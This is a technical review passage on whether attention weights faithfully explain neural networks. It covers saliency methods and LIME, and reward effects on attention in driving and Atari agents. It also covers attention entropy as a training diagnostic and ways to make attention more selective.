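- Gradient × input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it.
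- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. This helps where the gradient at the input itself is close to zero because the network is already certain.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules specific to the type of layer.
- Occlusion removes one input at a time and records the change in the output.

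Convenience is a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Occlusion takes more compute, since n inputs require n + 1 forward passes.

Saliency methods also have problems. An input with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may change because the input is unusual rather than because information was lost. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known 2018 check on image classifiers, in which only two of the tested gradient methods fully passed. Several others produced similar-looking maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels, so a map can look reasonable even when the network has learned nothing useful.

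Lopardo and colleagues compared attention with these methods mathematically in 2024, for the one-layer classifier whose gradient the previous section gave. They also analysed LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. For long texts without repeated words, they proved that the LIME score of word t is approximately proportional to

r·(a_t v_t − a_h v_h),

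where r is the readout direction, and a_h and v_h are the attention weight and value vector of the placeholder that replaces the word. (With several heads, the score is an average over them.) If later layers ignore the word's value vector, so that r·v_t = 0, its attention weight drops out of the score however large it is.

Under uniform attention, a_t and a_h are both 1/n, and the formula reduces to r·(v_t − v_h)/n. LIME can therefore still rank the inputs when the attention weights are equal, although the ranking depends on the choice of placeholder. The proof covers a network without residual paths or further nonlinear layers, so it shows how the methods differ, but not how much they differ in a large transformer.

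Raw attention weights did worst in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's 2026 comparison, which suggests the same for larger models. There is still no general verdict on attention as explanation, and *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that now covers papers up to 2025, treats the question as under debate.

### What carries over to reinforcement-learning agents?

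Most of the early evidence comes from supervised recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, so the numbers don't transfer to agents. The finding about encoders probably does, because it depends on where the information is and not on how the network was trained. An agent that encodes each vehicle or unit separately and then attends to them once resembles the word-by-word classifiers, where attention weights and input importance agreed fairly well. An agent whose recurrent or self-attention layers mix the inputs first resembles the BiLSTM, where they agreed less. The better agreement came from networks whose weights varied, so it is weak evidence that nearly equal weights reflect importance.

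An agent's attention weights may also be harder to replace without changing its behaviour. A two-class prediction is a single number, but a policy with five actions and a value estimate gives five independent numbers. Attention weights over ten inputs can vary in nine independent directions, and keeping all five outputs fixed generally leaves four, compared with 177 for a two-class prediction on the average film review.

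Small differences also matter more for an agent. Jain and Wallace counted two predictions as equivalent if they differed by at most 0.01. If an agent's action probabilities differed by 0.01 at every step, it could take a different action at least once in up to 63 per cent of 100-step episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and everything after that action may be different too. Repeating these experiments on an agent therefore requires comparing whole episodes as well as single decisions.

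## What can attention measurements diagnose in a trained network?

Researchers use attention measurements not only to explain single decisions but also to compare agents trained with different rewards, to check whether an agent relies on the wrong inputs, and to get early warning of unstable training. Only some of these uses require attention to faithfully explain what the agent does.

Several reinforcement-learning papers confusingly use the word "attention" for saliency. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) and *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) both study Atari agents without attention layers. They use "attention" to mean a saliency map, which estimates how strongly the output depends on each part of the screen. Saliency can be very uneven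 even when attention weights are equal, as in the earlier example of a driving agent whose encoder maps distant vehicles to zero. These papers' reports that an agent's attention became focused during training are therefore not evidence that policy gradients make attention weights selective.

### Does the reward change where the weights go?

Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured actual attention weights in three driving agents. They used soft actor-critic, a method that adds a bonus for varied actions and, unlike PPO, improves the policy by following the critic's estimates. The agents share an architecture and training data but have different rewards:

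- The basic agent loses a point for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light.
- The minimal agent also gains 0.2 for making progress and loses 0.2 for leaving its planned route.
- The complete agent has all of these terms, plus a bonus for comfort, a penalty for speeding and a penalty that grows as the time to a collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

Each agent sees 280 inputs, and 16 learned queries attend to them. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the weights over heads and queries, then added them up by type of input. Here are the resulting percentages, with the multiple of the uniform share in brackets:

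| Inputs | Uniform share | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 route waypoints | 3.6 | 7.1 (2.0) | 33.5 (9.4) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| 40 inputs for other vehicles | 14.3 | – | 4.2 (0.3) | 5.6 (0.4) |
| 200 road points | 71.4 | 63.2 (0.9) | 42.7 (0.6) | 52.1 (0.7) |

The waypoints get twice their uniform share of attention in the basic agent, although nothing in its reward concerns the route and the paper describes the route as nearly irrelevant to it. The low shares for other vehicles may partly reflect empty slots, since the 40 vehicle inputs are reserved for the eight nearest vehicles at five moments. If half of those inputs were empty and masked, the vehicles' uniform share would be 7.7 per cent, not much above the 6.8 per cent they received in the complete agent when a collision threatened.

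Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route follows the navigation reward. This fits the difference between the basic and minimal agents, but the minimal and complete agents have identical navigation terms, and the complete agent gives the route only half as much attention. The researchers attribute this drop to the collision penalty drawing attention to other vehicles. That explanation has little support, because only 1.4 of the 17 percentage points the route lost went to other vehicles, while 9 went to the road and 6 to the car's own state and the traffic lights. The complete agent's reward also adds three terms at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty.

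The comparison also rests on small samples, with one trained network per reward and only 3 scenarios driven by the basic agent, against 50 for the others. Starting all three networks from the same random seed didn't remove chance from training, because a different reward soon leads to different experience. The reward therefore may not be the only explanation for the differences, though Benabdelouahad and colleagues infer from the shared seed that it is. Training several networks per reward would show how much attention varies between runs with the same reward. The attention weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained text classifiers varied widely on some data, which suggests that this variation can be large.

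### Attention and danger within a single drive

In the same study, the researchers tested whether the complete agent attends more to other vehicles as collision risk rises. Within single drives, the average rank correlation between risk and attention to vehicles was 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44). When they pooled the time steps from all 50 drives, the correlation was only 0.09.

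Pooling can hide a relationship in this way when drives have different baselines. Suppose that in one drive the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the vehicles' share of attention rises from 2 to 4 per cent. In another, the risk rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the share from 1 to 3 per cent. The correlation is 1 within each drive but 0.32 across all four points. But part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.09 arises because the within-drive average leaves out 19 drives in which the risk hardly changed, while the pooled figure includes them.

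The correlation doesn't arise simply because dangerous moments have more vehicles in view. Controlling for the number of vehicles only lowered one version of it from 0.262 to 0.247. Other results in the paper are weaker than they look:

- Attention to vehicles rose by 77 per cent from low to high risk in 16 drives, but the researchers had chosen those drives for their strong positive correlation.
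- They report that 81 per cent of the individual correlations are statistically significant. Successive time steps are a tenth of a second apart and closely resemble each other, so they count for far fewer independent observations than the test assumes.
- The complete agent gave vehicles more attention than the minimal agent during safe phases in 16 of 26 drives, which the paper calls a "vigilance prior". A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about 16 per cent of the time. The reported average gap of 151 per cent covers only the 16 drives that fit the pattern.

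A strong correlation also doesn't imply safe driving. In one scenario, the correlation was 0.77 for the complete agent and 0.99 for the basic agent, whose run ended early after 39 steps. The basic agent crashed in two of its three scenarios.

The paper's entropy figures can't show whether attention was diffuse, because they are computed from the total attention to each of the five types of input. This category entropy was 1.77 bits in safe phases and 1.80 in dangerous ones. Perfectly uniform attention over the 280 inputs would give only 1.33 bits, because most of the inputs are road points, so a higher category entropy can mean that attention has moved further from uniform. The category shares can't show whether attention was diffuse either, because they are averaged over 16 queries, each of which could select different inputs.

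Benabdelouahad and colleagues point out that testing whether the reward changes the distribution of attention weights doesn't require the weights to be a faithful explanation, because the test concerns only the weights themselves. But they also recommend using attention to verify that a reward has taught an agent to monitor the right things, which does require faithfulness. If attention were exactly uniform, the route would get 3.6 per cent of it under every reward, and this check would show no difference between agents even if their encoders had learned to extract quite different information.

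### Saliency as a check on an agent's strategy

Saliency doesn't have that limitation, because it accounts for the encoder and the later layers. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) used it to study agents trained on three versions of the video game Pong: the ordinary game, a distractor version with a second ball that earned nothing, and a dual version in which returning the second ball earned a point and missing it lost one. They trained 50 agents on each version with an actor-critic method and used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure the saliency of each ball, paddle and score display.

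In the distractor version, the worthless ball still had some saliency at the end of training. This might mean that the agents hadn't learned to ignore it, or only that they had to detect it to avoid it. To find out, the researchers set up 100 situations where both balls arrived at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Agents generally went for the ball with more saliency, and those from the distractor version still went for the worthless ball some of the time, which confirmed that they hadn't learned to ignore it.

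In the 2025 follow-up, Beylier and colleagues swapped the colours of the balls and found the same preferences. They also compared four learning algorithms on Atari games, with ten agents for each. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock out bricks, the bricks had about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained with two value-based methods (DQN and QR-DQN) and about 20 per cent in agents trained with PPO and a related actor-critic method. Changing the colour of the bricks made the value-based agents fail almost completely, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any of the agents.

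These percentages have a similar problem to the driving shares. The follow-up sums saliency over all of an object's pixels, so large objects like the wall of bricks tend to score highly. The comparison between algorithms avoids most of this problem because every agent saw the same kinds of image. The recolouring experiment is stronger evidence than the maps because it changes the bricks and measures the effect on play.

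Another of their case studies lacks such a test. PPO agents controlled a simulated arm to press coloured buttons. Agents trained with the buttons in fixed positions relied more on the arm's joint and force sensors than on vision. Agents trained with buttons that moved had significantly more saliency on the buttons. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had overfitted to the fixed positions. But the second group also scored far lower, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the groups differ in skill as well as in what they rely on. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test the suggestion directly.

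### Comparing agents with human gaze

Guo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with the predictions of a model of where expert players look. They trained the agents on six Atari games, with five random seeds per game, and measured saliency by blurring small patches of the screen, much as Mott and colleagues did. The average correlation between the agents' maps and the model's predictions was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards.

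Similarity to human gaze starts above zero because even an untrained network responds to edges and bright objects, where people also tend to look. A value of 1 is not a realistic maximum, since the gaze model's own correlation with real gaze on new frames was 0.56. Over the course of training, similarity to human gaze had an average correlation of 0.81 with the game score, but this is limited evidence because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. A comparison of agents trained with different algorithms, which is less open to this problem, gave a correlation of 0.63 over five games.

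Guo and colleagues also tried to diagnose why agents fail. They collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life and compared the agent's saliency with human gaze. They attributed a failure to perception if the two were less similar than usual, and to poor decision-making if they were more similar, since they assumed the agent had then registered the right objects. By this test, failures in Montezuma's Revenge were mostly perceptual, while those in Ms Pac-Man and Seaquest came from poor decisions. In one Ms Pac-Man frame, the saliency and gaze maps both highlight the player's character and a ghost, but the agent runs into the ghost.

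This diagnosis depends on saliency being faithful. Similarity to human gaze shows only that a map is plausible, because an agent might use information that people ignore. In Ms Pac-Man, similarity rises before a death, perhaps simply because a ghost is then next to the player. The important objects occupy one small area, so any two maps are more likely to overlap.

In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen made the more general criticism that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but don't explain it. An explanation based on a map has to yield a prediction that researchers can check by changing the state of the game. According to Beylier and colleagues, Atrey and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the claims they reviewed had experimental support, though the others may still be true. Guo and colleagues accept the criticism and present their comparison as a way to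 find frames that deserve such an experiment. A saliency map used this way doesn't have to be faithful every time, because the experiment will expose the cases where it misleads.

### When attention shifts without predicting success

Attention weights can also show whether a robot that follows written instructions attends to the object in the instruction. *DeRail* (2026) studies what happens when the instruction changes while the robot is already moving. In the examples shown, attention stayed mostly on the gripper and the old target. Changing the instruction at step 24 altered the attention map less than making the same change at the start, by 46 per cent in the external camera's view and 55 per cent in the wrist camera's view. The maps average over all the heads in the last layer, which could hide a head whose attention did move to the new target.

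The robot's attention doesn't move, but that may not be why it fails. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a similar link in world action models, which predict a video of the scene together with the robot's movements. These models learn from demonstrations rather than reward, and they often repeat a task from training regardless of the instruction. Training on scenes with several possible instructions raised one model's success rate from 11 to 48 per cent.

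In these models the image patches issue the queries and the words of the instruction are among the inputs. Ji and colleagues looked at the words that distinguish one instruction from the others for the same scene, and measured two things:

- The total attention on these words did not change consistently. In four comparisons between a model and a retrained version of it, the total fell by 21 per cent in one, rose by 17 per cent in another, and showed no significant change in the other two.
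- Selectivity, which compares the target object's patches with those of the other objects, rose in all four. In the original model, the target's patches attended to the distinguishing words about 1 to 3 per cent more than the other patches did. After training the difference was between 5 and 27 per cent.

Neither total attention nor selectivity predicted which instructions the robot would carry out. Across 24 instructions and two models, their rank correlations with the success rate were −0.01 and −0.02. The confidence intervals run from roughly −0.3 to +0.25, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The selectivity correlation was calculated from only 10 of the 30 layers. Ji and colleagues stress that these results don't show that changing the attention weights would be ineffective.

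They had somewhat more success with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify the target's patches from the network's internal activations. An increase of one standard deviation in the probe's accuracy was associated with about three times the odds of success, though this was only just significant (p = 0.045). In a more direct test, they amplified the part of the target's representation that depends on the instruction, without retraining the model, and success on a set of picking tasks rose from 4 to 53 per cent. The instruction had reached the representation of the target, but too weakly to control the robot's behaviour. A map of attention weights can't reveal this weakness. Using attention to predict whether a robot will follow an instruction requires a demonstrated link between attention and behaviour, and they found none here.

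### Entropy as a warning during training

Attention entropy can also be a warning sign during training. In transformers for images, speech, translation and language, very low attention entropy often accompanies unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or diverges. This is the entropy collapse that Giorlandino and Goldt produced with large initial weights. A high learning rate can also cause it. The lowest entropy a layer can reach falls exponentially as the matrices that produce the scores grow, so moderate growth can sharply concentrate the attention weights.

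One remedy divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most the matrix can stretch a vector) and multiplies it by a learned factor. This prevents the collapse in attention entropy and makes training more stable. But it changes every linear layer in the network, so its success doesn't show that low attention entropy caused the instability. Entropy can still serve as a warning sign if it coincides with instability, even if it doesn't faithfully explain anything.

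A low value is not always a bad sign, however. A head that learns to select the right input will have low entropy too, as in Iqbal and Sha's critics. Nor does a high value rule out selection if it comes from averaged weights. Comparing two entropies helps to separate these cases. One is the mean of the entropies in individual states, and the other is the entropy of the weights after averaging over states. Take a head with four inputs, and divide both entropies by ln 4:

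| Head | Mean of the entropies | Entropy of the mean weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uniform | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stuck on one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selects one input, which varies with the state | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference is the mutual information between the state and the attended input, so it measures how much the choice of input depends on the state. It can mislead when the order of the inputs already carries meaning. If the first slot always holds the nearest vehicle, a head that always attends to the nearest vehicle will look as if it ignores the state.

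### Attention entropy and unstable updates in language models

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses attention entropy to decide which parts of a language model's answer to learn from. The model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to solve mathematical problems with a policy-gradient method related to GRPO. The researchers ranked the tokens of each answer by how widely the model's attention was spread when it produced them, and then trained on only some of the tokens or gave them different weights. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks and the accuracy on AIME, the hardest of them:

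| Tokens used in training | Average (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 34.4 | 5.8 |
| A random 20 per cent | 33.7 | 8.1 |
| The 20 per cent with the lowest entropy | 31.7 | 5.6 |
| The 20 per cent with the highest entropy | 22.1 | 4.6 |
| All, with emphasis moving from low to high entropy | 37.2 | 9.8 |
| All, with emphasis moving from high to low entropy | 36.9 | 3.8 |

Training on a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them, so using less data doesn't explain the poor result for high-entropy tokens. Five of the eight runs on those tokens collapsed, for example by producing very short answers. The other three averaged 12.3 per cent on AIME, more than twice the score of ordinary training. But the researchers could identify these three only after they had succeeded, so their average doesn't show how well a new run is likely to do.

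High-entropy tokens also produced gradients whose direction varied widely relative to the gradient from all tokens. This is compatible with low entropy being the warning sign in entropy collapse, because entropy collapse is a fall in a layer's overall entropy, while this study ranks tokens by entropy within one answer. Every answer has a top fifth in that ranking, however concentrated its attention is overall.

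The improvement from reweighting was fairly robust. It was about the same whether the entropy came from a shallow, middle or deep layer, and across three seeds the 2.8-point gain was several times the variation between runs. The evidence for emphasising low-entropy tokens first is weaker, because the reverse order gave nearly the same average score and did worse mainly on AIME. Attention entropy correlated only weakly with the model's uncertainty about the next word (r = −0.19).

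Attention doesn't have to be a faithful explanation for this use either. The reweighting works if entropy predicts which updates are stable, and accuracy after training tests that directly.

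## Which tests tell the causes apart, and what makes attention more selective?

Suppose that an agent trained with PPO observes 16 entities, such as the vehicles around it, and that someone reports a normalised attention entropy of 0.98. If the number describes one head in one state, the weights typically differ from 1/16 by about a third. For example, one entity might have 16 per cent of the weight and the others 5.6 per cent each. There are five likely causes:

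- Averaging in the measurement. The heads are selective, but someone averaged their weights over heads or states before computing the entropy.
- A ceiling on the scores. The layer can't produce large differences between scores, however long it trains.
- Too little gradient. The gradient on the query and key matrices points in a useful direction but is very small.
- Too much noise. The gradient is useful on average, but sampling noise hides it.
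- No need for selection. The agent earns as much from a plain average as it would from selective attention.

The table shows the expected result of six tests under each cause. These predictions follow from the mechanisms in the earlier sections, and no study cited so far ran all six tests on one agent. Several causes can operate at once.

| Test | Averaging in the measurement | Ceiling on the scores | Too little gradient | Too much noise | No need for selection |
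|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each head in each state | Well below 0.98 for some heads | High, often near the lowest value the layer allows | High | High, with preferences that differ between training runs | High |
| Uniform weights swapped in at test time | Reward falls if the agent relies on selection | Small fall at most | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Retraining with uniform weights | Reward falls if the task needs selection | Little change or a small fall | Little change | Little change | Little change, with reward near the best known |
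| Supervised imitation of a good policy | Selective heads again | Diffuse, and copies the policy poorly | Selective after a long plateau | Selective fairly soon | Diffuse, but copies the policy well |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of query and key gradients | Adequate while attention was forming | Not informative | Adequate, but the gradients are tiny | Low, and rises with batch size | Near zero at any batch size |
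| Larger batch or longer training | Little change in the reported value | No change | Longer training helps | A larger batch helps | No change |

### Checks that need no new training

Computing the entropy per head and per state takes only a few recorded episodes and can reveal groups that an overall mean hides. In the language models studied in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, tokens with concentrated attention and tokens with diffuse attention remained two distinct groups throughout reinforcement learning.

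The formula for the scores can limit how selective attention is. The brain-decoding networks in *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* use the score 1/(1 + ln(1 + d)), where d is the distance between query and key. This score lies between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times another. If our agent used it, a head that favoured one of the 16 entities as strongly as possible would have a normalised entropy of 0.981, so a value of 0.98 would mean that the head was about as selective as it could be.

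However, the ceiling doesn't explain the brain-decoding results. With three inputs, the same limit allows a normalised entropy as low as 0.89, but the trained networks stayed above 0.998. The researchers also conclude that bounded scores can't fully account for such high entropies.

### Why the two uniform controls can disagree

Setting every attention weight to 1/16 in the trained agent tests whether that network relies on the differences between its attention weights. Retraining with uniform attention weights tests only whether a network of the same design can learn the task without those differences.

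The answers can differ because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, the attention parameters and the other layers train together and come to depend on each other. If one head always retrieves the nearest vehicle, the later layers may fail when that head returns an average of all 16 instead. But a network trained only with averages could learn to make the selection in its encoder and drive just as well.

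Reward can also fall after the swap because the later layers receive an attention output unlike any from training. This concern is limited for a single head at 0.98, because by the bound given earlier its output moves by at most about a third of the radius of the ball that contains the value vectors. The output of a selective head can move much further. A gentler test replaces the weights with the head's own average over many states, which keeps any fixed preference for certain inputs and removes only the changes in the weights from state to state.

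As with the brain-decoding networks, the retrained control is not very informative about an agent whose attention is already diffuse. A similar reward supports the explanation that the task does not require selective attention only if that reward is also close to the best any agent has achieved on the task.

### Separating noise from a missing benefit

One can measure the signal-to-noise ratio by freezing the agent and computing the cosine similarity between gradients from about ten independent batches, as Ilyas and colleagues did, but only for the query and key matrices. The calculation should use only the policy's loss, because a critic that shares the layer adds its own gradient. It should also use the first update on each batch, before clipping removes any samples.

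The earlier worked example with 16 inputs needed about 430 episodes for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If the query and key gradients of a large network were as noisy as in that example, their expected similarity would be about 0.13 between two batches of 64 episodes and 0.60 between two batches of 640. If selection had no effect on reward, the similarity would stay near zero at both batch sizes.

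A similarity near zero can have other causes, though. If the readout hasn't learned to use the attention output, the scores get no useful gradient, even in a task that requires selection. The same happens if the policy has become nearly deterministic. The measurement is therefore worth repeating at several points in training.

Imitation can help tell these cases apart. The experimenter records the states and actions of a policy that plays well, then trains a fresh copy of the agent's network to predict the actions from the states. Each state has a target action, so noise from later rewards no longer affects training. If attention becomes selective, the architecture can attend selectively and the problem lies in the reinforcement-learning signal. If attention stays diffuse but the copy predicts the actions accurately and plays well, the network doesn't need selective attention.

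The choice of imitation loss also affects how selective the attention maps are. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) studies robot policies that learn from demonstrations and use an attention layer to find the relevant part of the image. It reports noisy attention maps when the network predicts actions by direct regression, and cleaner but still diffuse maps with another objective called IMLE. Flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into actions step by step, gave tighter maps, similar to those from the paper's usual diffusion objective. A diffuse map from one imitation loss is therefore weak evidence that the task needs no selection.

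### Testing which inputs the agent uses

None of these tests shows which of the 16 entities affect the agent's decisions. Finding that out requires changing the entities and checking whether the action probabilities change. Three common ways to do this are removing an entity, replacing it with another, and transferring part of the network's internal computation from one state to another.

Removing an entity can create an input the agent never encountered in training, a problem already noted for saliency methods. If the features are positions relative to the agent, setting them all to zero puts a vehicle exactly where the agent is, and the agent may brake for a collision that isn't there. Masking the entity avoids this if the agent trained with varying numbers of entities. But each of the remaining 15 entities then gets 1/15 of the weight instead of 1/16, so its contribution grows by about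 7 per cent.

*VAttnPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models on images and text from reward, includes a pilot experiment that tested attention by masking. The experiment blocked all attention to chosen tokens, so that no other position could read their keys or value vectors. Masking tokens ranked higher by attention affected behaviour by a different amount than masking lower-ranked ones, even when the two groups had the same average position. So attention ranks can contain information about input use, but in our agent a ranking might depend on weights that differ by a few per cent.

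Resampling replaces an entity's features with those of an entity from another recorded state. Averaging over many replacements shows how much the agent depends on the original features. Each replacement is realistic by itself, but combining it with the rest of the state may create an impossible situation, such as two vehicles in the same place. Choosing replacements from similar states reduces this problem but also makes the changes smaller. With a simulator, the best option is often to move or delete the vehicle in the simulated world and let the simulator compute everything the agent observes.

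Patching shows which part of the network produces the effect. Suppose that the agent brakes with probability 0.9 when a pedestrian is 5 metres away and 0.1 when the pedestrian is 40 metres away. If inserting the pedestrian's value vector from the near state into a run on the far state raises the probability of braking to 0.8, while inserting only the attention weights from the near state leaves it at 0.1, then most of the selection happens in the encoder. However, patching can combine a value vector with attention weights that the network never produced together in training.

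All three methods can miss redundant inputs. If either of two vehicles is enough to make the agent brake, changing one at a time has no effect. Testing every pair of the 16 entities takes 120 comparisons instead of 16.

### Making the scores larger

The simplest way to sharpen attention is to divide the scores by a temperature below 1. In the example where one entity has 16 per cent of the weight, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 34 per cent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to more than 99.9 per cent. Lowering the temperature strengthens the original preference whether it was useful or came from noise. Training with a low temperature also enlarges the gradients on the scores, but the noise in those gradients grows by the same factor.

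*STAIRS-Former* (2026) reports an attempt to correct uniform attention in this way, using transformers trained on recorded experience to control teams of agents, with temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. With strong sharpening, the network attended almost exclusively to the token that carries its history at every time step, regardless of the situation, and performance fell.

The brain-decoding researchers retrained their networks at seven temperatures from 1 down to 0.001. At the lowest, normalised entropy fell to between 0.03 and 0.29, but performance was 2.6 to 23.7 points worse than with uniform weights. When they chose the temperature by validation loss, the differences from uniform weights ranged from −0.95 to +1.28 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Removing the ceiling therefore allowed sharp attention but did not detectably improve performance. These networks averaged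 only three or seven inputs and had little training data, so an agent with many entities might benefit more.

A network can also learn its own temperature. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes a transformer that computes a temperature in each layer from that layer's input. The researchers had to keep it within a fixed range because it otherwise drifted and made performance worse. Another option is to initialize the query and key matrices with larger values, within the limit that Giorlandino and Goldt's experiment showed.

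### Improving the training signal

If noise is the cause, larger batches and better value estimates are the most direct remedies. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes either four times as many independent episodes or a critic that halves the standard deviation of the noise in the advantages. In the worked example, such a critic would reduce the episodes needed for a ratio of 1 from about 430 to 107. None of the studies cited here measured attention entropy at several batch sizes, so the effect on attention is still a prediction.

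An auxiliary loss gives the attention layer a training signal besides reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 method that improved the scores of Atari agents by learning attention masks through self-supervision, with the observations as the training target. These masks multiply features directly and, unlike softmax attention weights, needn't sum to 1, so the result doesn't show that the same loss would make softmax attention more selective.

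Pretraining can have a lasting effect on where attention goes. *FlowScope* (2026) compares policies for surgical robots that were pretrained on different targets and then fine-tuned on demonstrations. After pretraining on the robot's own movements, 24.5 per cent of the image tokens' attention went to a token that describes the robot's state. After fine-tuning, the figure was still 21.3 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for both a policy trained from scratch and one pretrained on the movement of the scene. The extra attention to the robot's state therefore came from the pretraining target and persisted through fine-tuning, whether or not the final task needed it.

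Pretraining may also help transformers that learn by interacting with an environment. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (2025) describes this training as less stable in practice and proposes pretraining the transformer before it acts on its own. But *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that, with a suitable training setup, transformers matched or outperformed several other networks, including GTrXL, the gated transformer described earlier. Both results concern learning and performance, and a transformer can perform well without selective attention.

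When early success is too rare to teach the agent which inputs matter, the best-supported remedy is to train first on easier versions of the task, because there are proofs that attention becomes selective under this kind of curriculum. A curriculum won't help if the agent can earn reward on the easy versions by averaging its inputs.

### Replacing the softmax

Softmax never gives any input a weight of exactly zero. A family of alternatives called α-entmax, which *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes, gives each input the weight

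a_i = [(α − 1)s_i − c]^(1/(α−1))

if the expression in brackets is positive, and zero otherwise. The threshold c makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1 the result approaches softmax, and at α = 2 it is called sparsemax. *The Explanation Game* (2020) defines the whole family as the weights that maximise the average score plus a bonus for spreading the weight. For softmax the bonus is the Shannon entropy, and for sparsemax it is (1 − Σ a_i²)/2.

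Bica and colleagues use a different rule to match words with image patches. They rescale each word's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, set those below 1/n to zero, and divide the rest by their sum. The table shows the weight of one of 16 inputs when its score exceeds all the others, which are equal, by a given amount:

| Score difference | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax | Rescaling with a threshold |
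|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.227 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.473 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rescaling rule turns even a trivial difference into complete selection, so you can't tell from its weights how strong a preference was. But Bica and colleagues adopted it because they were concerned that softmax would be too selective, concentrating on one patch when a word like "dog" should match all the patches that show the dog. Their rule can give those patches equal weights.

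Sparsemax also changes the gradient. As long as every input has some weight, the gradient is ∂L/∂s_i = g·(v_i − v̄), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output. This is n times the softmax gradient at uniform attention, or 16 times for our agent. But the noise is also 16 times as large, and Adam would largely cancel the difference in scale. Once an input's weight reaches zero, its score gets no gradient through that head. If noise pushes a useful entity below the threshold in some situation, the head can attend to it again only if other changes in the network raise its score.

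Measured effects outside reinforcement learning are mixed. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) replaced softmax with sparsemax in a summarization network, but performance collapsed unless the top layer of the decoder was left unchanged.

### Controlling entropy directly

A penalty on attention entropy H, like the one in the Atari experiment, adds λH to the loss. If gradient descent adjusts the scores directly, the earlier approximation for H near uniformity implies that the penalty changes δ_i, the difference between input i's score and the mean score, at a rate of λδ_i/n. Existing differences therefore grow exponentially, but scores that are exactly equal stay equal. The penalty amplifies a preference whether the agent learned it from reward or it came from the random initial weights. The Atari agents' attention developed clear peaks without reducing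 reward, but Nikulin and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty would stop an agent from relating objects that are far apart.

The clearest recent evidence in reinforcement learning concerns the opposite problem, attention that becomes too concentrated. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformer critics by regression on recorded data for simulated control tasks, with each number in the state and the action as a separate input. Enlarging the critic from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters sharply reduced attention entropy, and the success rate on one group of five tasks dropped from 46 to 6 per cent.

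They then added a term −αH to the loss, which rewards higher entropy, and adjusted α during training: it rises while entropy is below a chosen target and shrinks towards zero while entropy is above it. Each layer has its own α, with a separate one for the token that collects the final value estimate. With these additions the largest critic performed 43 per cent better than the smallest, averaged over 25 tasks, whereas earlier methods got 10.6 per cent worse on average as they grew.

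In a separate comparison on the five tasks, a fixed reward for entropy also helped the largest critic, but significantly less than steering towards a target. Changing the entropy is better evidence than a correlation between entropy and success, although the extra loss also changes the gradients in the rest of the network. Because α is always positive, the method only pushes entropy upwards, and the experiments found that sharp attention can be the problem. The method's success therefore doesn't suggest that our agent needs an entropy penalty.

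### Is a sharper map more faithful?

One reason to force attention to be sparse is that classifiers can predict accurately even when their attention favours the wrong part of the input, as *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) describes. In most of the paper's cases, the weights were not sparse, so the relevant part could still contribute through a smaller weight. An entropy penalty discourages this, and sparsemax can prevent it by setting small weights to exactly zero.

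But a zero attention weight blocks only the information stored at that position. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained BiLSTM and transformer text classifiers with softmax and with sparser alternatives. They measured how widely each position's representation depended on the words of the text, using a normalised entropy that is 1 when all words matter equally. For the BiLSTM on film reviews, this entropy was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Even if sparsemax put weight on only a few positions, each of them would therefore still have contained information from much of the review.

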